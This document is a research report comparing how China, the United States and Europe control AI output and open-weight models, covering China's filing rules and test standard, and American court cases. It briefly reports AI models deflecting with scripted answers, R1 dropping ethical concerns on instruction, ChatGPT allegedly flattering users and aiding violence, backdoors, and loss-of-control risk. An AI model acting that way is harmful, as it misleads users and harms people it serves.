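# AI Safety and Openness in China, Compared with the United States and Europe

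## Terms, institutions and the places where an AI answer can be controlled

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write and carry out tasks. Governments and companies limit what these models may produce, and the limits vary by country. China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to keep the output within political limits. The United States leaves most of these decisions to the companies. The European Union has laws on illegal and misleading content, and places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

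Chinese companies also give away some of the world's most capable models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the startup Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the model itself by 4 November. Moonshot met that deadline. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, welcomed the release in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), which cited a ministry count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models worldwide.

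Neither the developer nor the state can recall those copies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported in *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI also lists this permanence as a benefit, because users can build on a model that no provider can change or shut down.

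China controls political speech, yet it lets its companies release models that it cannot take back. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not simply chosen openness. In Webster's view, the government could stop the releases and has not yet settled how to balance them against control. President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a July 2026 speech. The contradiction is also smaller than it seems, because some of the political limits on a Chinese chatbot are in the downloadable file. Others are in software that stays on the company's servers.

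### Regulators and developers

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of online content and generative AI services. A company must complete a CAC procedure called filing before it can legally launch a model to the Chinese public, as the China Media Project explained in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Filing combines an assessment with registration. The tests used in filing come from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the government. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models.

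*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University that makes GLM. MiniMax is a smaller startup, and ByteDance is the company behind TikTok.

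The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. They keep their strongest models closed and offer them only as hosted services, which customers reach through an app, a website or a programming interface (API). Mistral, a French company, is the best-known European developer and publishes many of its models.

### Open weights and open-source software

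A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output for a given input. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. A model has open weights if its developer publishes these numbers for download, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it. A licence sets the legal terms of use. Meinhardt and colleagues report that the licences of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 allow broad use, modification and redistribution. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 also requires attribution from services with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

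Open-source software gives users more than open weights do, because a programmer can read, change and rebuild its source code. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way to learn which texts the developer removed from the training data or which answers it rewarded. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks AI developers to supply a recipe for the data as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds none that includes one. A Swiss public consortium, however, has published a model together with its data and training code. In China the looser usage is standard, and People's Daily tells its readers that "open source" in AI mainly means open weights.

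The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, Webster notes, although some developers also publish versions small enough for a phone. Many people therefore use open weights on a third party's machines. The American company Cloudflare, for example, runs a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai on its own servers and sells access to it. Customers who use the model this way don't have the weights or deal with Z.ai.

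### One question, four places of control

The Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and China's censors suppress discussion of the killings. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to discuss the square's historical significance, and the model returned an apology and a statement that it could not answer. A refusal like this can come from any of four places.

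The earliest place to control an answer is the pre-training data. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from a very large collection of text that the developer selects. If the developer removes accounts of the killings, the model will learn little about them. Otherwise, the model can describe them unless a later control prevents it.

In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, for instance by training it on sample answers and rewarding some responses over others. DeepSeek calls this step "optimization training". A developer can repeat it without starting again from raw text. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 in July and later post-trained it further to produce Kimi K3.1 Pro. Post-training can teach a model to refuse, which means stating openly that it will not answer, or to deflect, which means avoiding the request without openly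 refusing it. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 deflected with a patriotic declaration that Taiwan has always been part of China. Naseh and colleagues gathered about 10,000 English prompts that R1 would not properly answer. R1 gave templated responses of this kind to 97 percent of them and explicitly refused fewer than 3 percent, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the behaviour.

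The next place to control an answer is in the instructions from the operator, meaning whoever runs the model for others. The operator can begin every conversation with text that the user normally does not see. Cloudflare's sample code for the Z.ai model starts with an instruction to be a friendly assistant; another operator could tell the model to avoid Chinese politics. Instructions alone can change a model's behavior a great deal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment on conflicts of values, not specific to China, in which R1 was by default among the models most likely to put an ethical concern first. When instructed to leave the concern out, R1 did not resist in any of 100 cases. Its written reasoning raised the concern in 83 of them but dropped it each time.

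The last place an answer can be controlled is the service-side filter, software around a hosted model that blocks or replaces questions or answers. Services outside China use such filters too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) attributes a high refusal rate in the consumer version of Google's Gemini to its safety filters. An audit of DeepSeek's official API, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), suggests that filters do not account for most of what a Chinese service withholds. Only 12 of its 646 politically sensitive topics produced an error or an empty reply, and its larger finding was that the content of answers had been changed. DeepSeek's consumer app may filter more heavily than the API.

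| Place of control | Person who downloads the weights | Developer's hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Gets the effects, usually without seeing the data | Has the same effects |
| Post-training | Gets the effects and can train the model further | Has the same effects; the developer decides on changes |
| Operator's instructions | Writes new ones or leaves them out | The developer can set them, and API customers can often add their own |
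| Service-side filter | Has none unless they add one | The developer runs it and can change it at any time |

A question typed into a company's own app therefore tests all four at once, and the answer does not show which one was responsible. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a limit in the serving software affects only the provider's own service, while a limit in the weights is present in every copy of the model. They add that their experiments cannot separate the two kinds of limit.

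Running a model on one's own machine helps separate the model's own behaviour from controls added by a hosting service. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 still withheld answers on Chinese politics when it ran locally, without DeepSeek's servers. The China Media Project got a template answer from a later version of R1 through OpenRouter, an American platform, when it asked about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. That result is weaker evidence, because OpenRouter passes requests to other companies that host the models, and one of those could have added instructions or a filter.

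Chinese rules address several of these places. The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has separate requirements for training data, for the model's output before any other processing, and for checks on what users type. A filter alone could not meet the requirement on unprocessed output, so developers have a reason to build political limits into the weights, even for a model they later give away.

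### Three meanings of "AI safety"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and English versions of Chinese documents have to pick one. The 2025 standard uses "Basic security requirements" in its own English title. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety", reasoning that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse.

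Even when correctly translated, "AI safety" can refer to at least three aims. The first is controlling content, which means keeping a model from producing statements that the authorities or the developer consider unacceptable, including political ones. The second is protecting users and other people from harm, such as damage to their health or exposure of their private data. The third is preventing catastrophes caused by misuse, such as using a model to build a weapon or attack a power grid, or by loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down an AI system. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square might still help with a cyberattack.

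The standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China covers the first two aims in a single list of 31 risks. The list includes incitement to subvert state power, gender discrimination, invasion of privacy and endangering someone's physical or mental health. It has no item specifically for loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction.

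Because of this mixture, analysts disagree about how to read Chinese promises. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, took it as a sign of "strong similarity" with international thinking on catastrophic risk. The China Media Project objects that ten of the signatories also contributed to the standard, and infers that "safety" in the pledge refers primarily to political security. The overlap shows that the companies use one word for both aims, but not that their concern about catastrophe is insincere, since a company can test for both political content and dangerous capabilities.

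Xi's July 2026 speech raises the same difficulty at the state level. It ended with a call to improve measures against "loss of control". Webster, following Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, thinks the phrase would include an AI system escaping human direction but has a broader meaning.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The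 leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, a lag about three months longer than Kimi's.

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until another open-weight model raises the best open score. Closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released, in which case the true lag is longer.

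The lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on the kind of test. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates an average lag of four months on general ability, as of 29 May 2026, but six to seven months on cybersecurity, as of 16 October. AISI also found a longer lag on harder security work. In its tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short cyber tasks, but only matched a closed model from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks.

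Public test questions may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the questions they can see. Three months is thus near the low end of the 2026 estimates. For cyberattacks, where the inability to recall a model matters most, the gap is probably closer to half a year.

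## How China defines acceptable output and tests for it

China has no general AI law. Its main rules for chatbots and image generators are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government bodies issued in July 2023. The Measures describe unacceptable output in broad terms. A national standard turns those terms into test questions and pass marks, which companies use when they file a service with the CAC.

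### The Interim Measures

Article 4 applies to companies that provide generative AI and to people who use it. Both must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve values that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including patriotism and the rule of law. The article forbids "fake and harmful information" and content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Other clauses cover discrimination, intellectual property, privacy, reputation and the accuracy of answers.

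The Measures do not define harm to the nation's image, so a company cannot tell from the text whether its chatbot may give an accurate but unflattering account of a government failure. It has reason to be cautious, because Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of what its model generates. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for instance, by further training), and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report users who break the law with its service, and keep the records.

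Article 17 requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and a filing. The Measures don't define this phrase either, but more than a thousand services have filed, so the CAC evidently reads it broadly. Strictly, the article refers to the filing of algorithms. *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) traces that duty to 2022 rules on recommendation feeds. The CAC runs a separate filing for generative AI services and cites the Measures as its basis.

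Article 21 bases penalties on other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn the company, circulate criticism of it or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The Measures set no fines of their own. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which would include blocking it.

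### What the exemption means for published weights

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without providing it to the public in mainland China. A bank can run a model for its own analysts without filing it, and a laboratory can train one for research.

The Measures do not mention weights or open-source models. They define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to offer a service, including through an API. On the plain wording, a developer that only publishes weights is not a provider, because weights generate nothing until someone runs them. The duties fall on whoever uses the weights to run a service for the Chinese public, so a company in Berlin that uses a Chinese-developed model to serve German customers has none. A regulator could still argue that letting anyone in China download a model is a way of providing it to the public.

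The exemption has limited effect on the best-known developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also run chatbots in China that must meet the rules, and training a second version for download, without the political limits, would take extra work.

Chinese businesses that build on other companies' models had a further reason to choose filed ones. In February 2024 TC260 released TC260-003, a technical document that was the forerunner of the 2025 national standard. It allowed a provider to build on a third party's foundation model (a general model that others adapt) only if that model had completed filing. The national standard does not contain this clause.

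The 2025 standard has rules for models that run on a user's own device. A company that puts a model on a phone as part of a service must have users activate it through official channels. The phone must check the model's output against a list of keywords and keep logs, and the company must send updates when the phone goes online. Model weights alone don't include these controls, and someone who downloads them independently can run the model without adding the controls or ever connecting the machine to the internet.

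### The list of risks and the banks of questions

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally voluntary, since "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard. However, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China describe it in the introduction as support for filing, testing and evaluation. TC260-003 was more direct and called for companies to submit an assessment report based on its tests when they filed.

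The 2025 standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups. For each group, it sets the smallest number of keywords and questions that a company must prepare per risk:

| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | General test questions per risk | Questions to refuse per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
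| Violations of other people's rights, such as defamation | 7 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in services such as medicine or finance | 2 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |

The first group is wider than its name suggests. Three of its eight risks are clearly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. Another three are terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence and pornography. The last two, false and harmful information and anything else the law prohibits, are broad enough to cover political speech or ordinary fraud.

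The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the company must update it at least once a week. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500, so the company chooses most of the list. The general question bank needs at least 2,000 questions and must cover every language and medium that the service supports. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses the questions it should refuse and answers the ones it should answer. The company must update, at least once a month, the general bank and the bank of questions the model should refuse.

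### Checks on training data

Testing starts before training. A company samples each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and may not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The term mainly covers the first four groups of risks in the table. After collecting the data, the company samples it again and must discard the source if it exceeds the same limit. If the company uses foreign data, it must also use a reasonable proportion of domestic data, but the 2025 standard does not specify that proportion.

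The company then has to filter everything that remains, using keywords, classification models or human checks. Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must pass. These limits are stricter than the limit for a single source. A developer could lawfully collect from sites where 4.5 percent of the content was unacceptable, but data collected only from such sites would fail the human check unless the filter removed some of the unacceptable content.

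TC260-003 had the same percentages but also prohibited companies from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies, which would seem to include many foreign news sites. The 2025 standard drops this rule. Developers may now have more freedom to use harmless pages from blocked sites, although the filter should still remove political material that falls under the 31 risks.

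The rules also cover the people who label examples for post-training. Labelers must pass an assessment, and they may not review items they labeled themselves. A reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer.

### Pass marks, with a worked example

The tests of the finished model apply to its unfiltered output. The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the general bank for human review and at least 1,000 for software checks. In both cases, at least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

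For the refusal tests, the company draws at least 300 questions from each of the two smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions from the bank of forbidden requests, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of those from the bank of permitted questions. The permitted questions have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a general chatbot that avoids every question about China cannot pass.

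Suppose a company tests a chatbot with the smallest samples allowed:

| Test | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human review | 960 of 1,000 answers acceptable (96 percent) | At least 90 percent | Pass |
| General questions, software review | 950 of 1,000 answers acceptable (95 percent) | At least 90 percent | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 297 of 300 refused (99 percent) | At least 95 percent | Pass |
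| Questions to answer | 24 of 300 refused (8 percent) | No more than 5 percent | Fail |

The chatbot is good at refusing forbidden questions but also refuses harmless ones, perhaps about marriage customs or the geography of Xinjiang. It fails the assessment of model output because the 2025 standard requires a model to pass every test in that part. The developer can train the model to refuse less often, but if the new version answered 16 forbidden questions instead of 3, its refusal rate on those questions would fall to 94.7 percent and it would fail that test instead.

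Stock answers are an easier way to pass the test of permitted questions. The test counts refusals, but the standard does not define a refusal. Under the standard, companies should improve how well answers match what the user wanted, but there is no pass mark for this, and an assessor only checks that the company has taken technical measures. A patriotic paragraph that avoids the question could therefore count as an answer. This incentive is consistent with DeepSeek-R1's tendency to deflect rather than refuse, though it does not prove that the rules caused the behaviour. R1 appeared before the 2025 standard, but TC260-003 already had both refusal tests with the same limits.

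Companies also have a good deal of influence over how hard the test is, because they build the question banks themselves. TC260-003 let them run the assessment in-house, provided that the people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legal part signed the report. A company could also report that it met the requirements only in part and describe how it would meet the rest later. Neither document automatically bars a company from filing if it fails the test, so the regulator decides whether a failure should block the filing.

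### Filing, inspection and enforcement campaigns

A company applies through the internet regulator's local office. If it runs its own model, it goes through the national filing. If its app calls a model that has already completed filing, it needs only a local registration. After launch, the company must show the model's name and the filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page.

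By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC added 497 filed services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Foreign companies also file. The business news outlet Yicai reported in November 2026 that Apple had extended the filing of Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops.

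A provider's obligations continue after launch. Under the standard, it must employ staff to monitor the quality and safety of output, accept complaints from the public and repeat its safety assessment after an important update. It must also check what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. TC260-003 set the threshold at three such entries in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the company choose and announce its own. Regulators can inspect a service under Article 19 of the Measures, and the company must then explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled them and how its algorithms work.

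The CAC also runs campaigns that reach products never filed with it. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against AI misuse, targeting unfiled services, tools that "undress" people in photographs, poor control of training data and missing labels. In June 2025 the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items of illegal content. The first phase of a similar campaign in 2026 covered more than 14,000 products and 6 million items, according to CAC totals in *AI Monthly* (2026), published by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The totals show that the CAC enforces its rules on a large scale, but they do not separate political cases from fraud or pornography, and "acting against" a product can mean anything from correcting it to removing it.

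### Labels and AI companions

Since 1 September 2025, the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* have required a label that users can see or hear, such as a line of text on a video, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as synthetic and names the service that produced it. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and mark posts that contain it as AI-generated. If they find no label but detect signs of AI generation, they must mark the post as suspected AI content. Users can ask the service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must first explain their responsibilities and then keep a record. The rules leave a gap for downloaded weights, because a model run on a private computer adds no label unless the software around it does.

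A separate regulation covers AI companions, which imitate a human personality and may maintain a relationship with the user over months. The CAC and four other departments published it in April 2026, and it took effect in July. It makes providers responsible for safety from deployment through upgrades to the end of the service and bars them from passing users' conversations to third parties, as GMT8 Press reported in *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The December 2025 draft suggests which harms regulators had in mind. It would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. One companion service was among the 133 that completed filing in September and October 2026.

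### What providers owe to people their models harm

A person defamed by a chatbot can sue its provider, but Chinese courts had no common guidance for such cases until 2026. In the first Chinese lawsuit over a hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact), the court found the provider not liable. In another case, the court held the provider liable after a model invented a criminal charge. *Technology Is No "Exemption Card"* (2026), the People's Court Daily account of how the Supreme People's Court drafted the guidance, cites both cases.

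That guidance is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinion on Lawfully Hearing Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 7 September 2026. Unless a law expressly provides otherwise, a developer or provider is liable only if it was at fault, meaning that it failed to take proper care. Judges should consider what precautions it took and what was technically possible. Self-driving cars and other physical products come under product liability instead, which depends on whether the product had a defect. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, defends the distinction in Legal Daily's *Translating the Rules* (2026), arguing that generative AI mainly produces information and does not directly cause physical injury.

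When a model generates content that damages someone's reputation or privacy, the provider is liable if that person notifies it and it does not promptly stop the output. The notice must include initial evidence and the person's real identity. A user who deliberately prompts a model to produce such content is also liable. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, justified this approach by arguing that a provider can't foresee what every user will type and that the volume of output is too large for anyone to review and block each infringement in advance (Zhong, 2026, *Who Is Liable When AI-Generated Content Infringes?*).

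The opinion also generally allows developers to train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has expressly refused or the training would significantly affect their interests. The court left open whether AI output can be copyrighted and when training on copyrighted works is fair use, two of the most disputed questions.

Under the opinion, judges should consider how open-source and closed models differ in their risks and in how well they can be controlled. Someone who provides free open-source code modules and has publicly explained their functions and safety risks may escape liability altogether, according to People's Court Daily's *People-Centred AI for Good* (2026). It is uncertain whether this protects a company that publishes weights, because weights are not code in the usual sense and the rule appears in the opinion's part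 on intellectual property, not its part on defamation and privacy.

### Is the regime mainly censorship, or mainly lenient?

Many outside observers see censorship as central to these rules. CSET translated a draft of a related training-data standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. It writes in its introduction that the draft's idea of safety includes physical safety and preventing disinformation, but also censoring content that criticises Party rule or portrays China unfavourably.

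The pass marks support this reading more than the list of risks does, since only 3 of the 31 risks are plainly political. Suppose a company builds the smallest question banks allowed, with the minimum number of questions on each political risk, and its model gives an unacceptable answer to every political question. The model could still pass the general test, where the three political risks make up 150 of the 2,000 questions, or 7.5 percent. It would fail the refusal test, where they make up at least 60 of 500 questions, or 12 percent, and the model may miss only 5 percent.

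A model that violates someone's rights whenever a test question gives it the opportunity, by defaming people or exposing their private data, could pass both tests. Such questions could make up as little as 7 percent of the general bank, and the refusal bank need not contain any. The standard therefore requires questions about political content in both banks, but questions about harm to individuals only in the general bank. It also requires questions about discrimination in both, which is hard to explain if political control is the only aim. The labelling and companion rules also address deception and dependence that have little to do with politics.

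The Measures became more lenient in some ways before they took effect. The April 2023 draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before launch, but the final version required this only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Library of Congress, 2023). The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final text more tolerant of immature services and more focused on innovation. Parts of the standard have also become more lenient. The 2025 version drops the rules on blocked information and unfiled foundation models, a requirement to steer conversations towards "positive" content, and another to assess the supply chain for chips. It also omits a general instruction to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help make biological weapons, though TC260 covers these dangers in its separate AI Safety Governance Framework. However, the 2025 version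 adds the rules for models on devices and checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

Local officials have reason to help companies through the process. Beijing gives applicants individual guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By February 2026 the city had 216 filed models, more than anywhere else in China. Growing totals are limited evidence of leniency, because the CAC counts the services that complete filing but does not publish how many fail, withdraw or never apply. Two months is also a long wait when developers release new models several times a year.

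The two readings can both be right, because they concern different demands. China is strict about what a public service may produce on political subjects, and it checks before launch. For example, a developer must train its model to avoid discussing the Tiananmen killings, even if it finds the regime easy to comply with otherwise. China is more lenient about private claims for damages, research, and anything a company offers only outside the mainland.

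Chinese officials would accept neither label. Article 3 of the Measures calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" and for "tolerant and cautious" supervision. The Supreme People's Court compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. People's Daily, in *Supreme People's Court Issues Opinion on AI Disputes* (2026), adds that heavy liability in the industry's early years would discourage innovation. Much of this reasoning is persuasive on its own terms. Si Yanli, the deputy head of the court's research office, pointed out that a convincing imitation of someone's voice now costs only a few yuan. A government could prohibit that without any political motive. The rationale is weakest on political speech. The Measures treat criticism that might harm the nation's image as a security matter, alongside terrorism, without explaining why.

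## How the United States leaves most output to companies and regulates the exceptions

No American law sets general limits on what a chatbot may say, and companies do not have to submit a model's answers for approval before launch. Congress and the states have passed laws against particular harms, such as fake nude images, and people who say a chatbot harmed them can sue. Companies decide the rest. Since 2025 the federal government has also tried to influence those decisions by refusing to buy models it considers ideologically biased.

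### The First Amendment and AI output

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars federal, state and local governments from restricting freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, which can limit what their own products output. If a law targets speech because of its content, courts usually require the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass that test, and laws against a particular viewpoint almost never do. A few kinds of speech have little or no protection, including fraud, defamation, true threats, obscenity and incitement to imminent lawless action.

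China's ban on content that harms the nation's image would fail this test. In 1989 the Supreme Court overturned a protester's conviction for burning the American flag.

All this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech, which the courts have not settled. The best-known case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of intimate exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions. When Setzer's mother sued, the company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how the two were alike. Conway let the product claims proceed, and the case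 settled in January 2026 before any appeals court reviewed the question.

Also in May 2025, Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. Cason found that the statement had no defamatory meaning in context, and that the host had not shown OpenAI to be at fault and could not recover damages. Cason applied ordinary defamation law, including its constitutional limits, and did not have to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

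TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* that AI output is protected speech (TechFreedom, 2026). Christian Dobson Santiago's law review article *The Listener's First Amendment* reaches a similar conclusion by treating the reader's rights as the ones that matter. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign "communist political propaganda". The senders were foreign governments whose own rights were doubtful, but the addressees had a right to receive their mail. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's output can be protected even if the chatbot has no rights.

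Without a limit, this argument would make almost any rule for chatbots suspect, since nearly everything they do consists of words. Dobson Santiago therefore argues that the First Amendment would cover the ideas a system expresses but not how a company designed it. Releasing a sexualised companion to children without checking their age, for example, would be a matter of design. The article acknowledges that this line is fragile, because a design defect can lie in what the chatbot says, as when a company builds one to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language.

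### Intimate images, children and elections

The main federal law on AI-generated content is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforces the removal rule. The Act doesn't require developers to stop their models from generating these images.

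Minnesota went further and banned AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, and on 2 October 2026 a federal appeals court halted the ban while the case continues (*US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, Reuters, 2026). The law imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it took care and did not know what a user was doing. The appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable, according to *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026). If the court requires knowledge or carelessness, the result would be closer to the fault-based approach of China's Supreme People's Court than to Minnesota's.

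States have also begun to regulate chatbots that act as companions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires a similar protocol on suicide. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit output. It allows people harmed by a violation to sue. The duties in these state laws resemble those in China's December 2025 draft rules on AI companions.

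No appeals court has yet ruled on whether such laws are constitutional, but a social media case suggests they could be challenged under the First Amendment. In February 2026, a federal court blocked a Virginia law on those grounds because it set daily limits on minors' use of social media platforms, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026). The chatbot laws may be safer, because a reminder restricts much less speech than a time limit does. A rule on sexual content is more vulnerable to a challenge, because it depends on what the chatbot says.

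Federal judges have ruled against two state laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates. In August 2025 a judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content. Montana's milder law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content. In September 2026 District Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political committee accused of breaking it, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that she found the law likely unconstitutional, so the decision may not be final. Both laws directly restricted political speech, which has the strongest protection in American law. China, by contrast, requires labels on all kinds of synthetic content.

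### Suits over what chatbots tell people

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). All of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

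The states rely on consumer protection law, which bars companies from misleading customers about their products. They claim in part that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. This makes the suits easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge, because the states can attack the company's advertising without asking a court to prohibit any particular answer. The attorneys general want court-ordered safeguards as well as financial penalties, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The safeguards are harder to separate from speech, because a safeguard for a chatbot will often be a rule about what it may say.

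OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that state policies should apply to the whole industry. It has also raised the First Amendment in a private suit by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She has told a federal court that free speech does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

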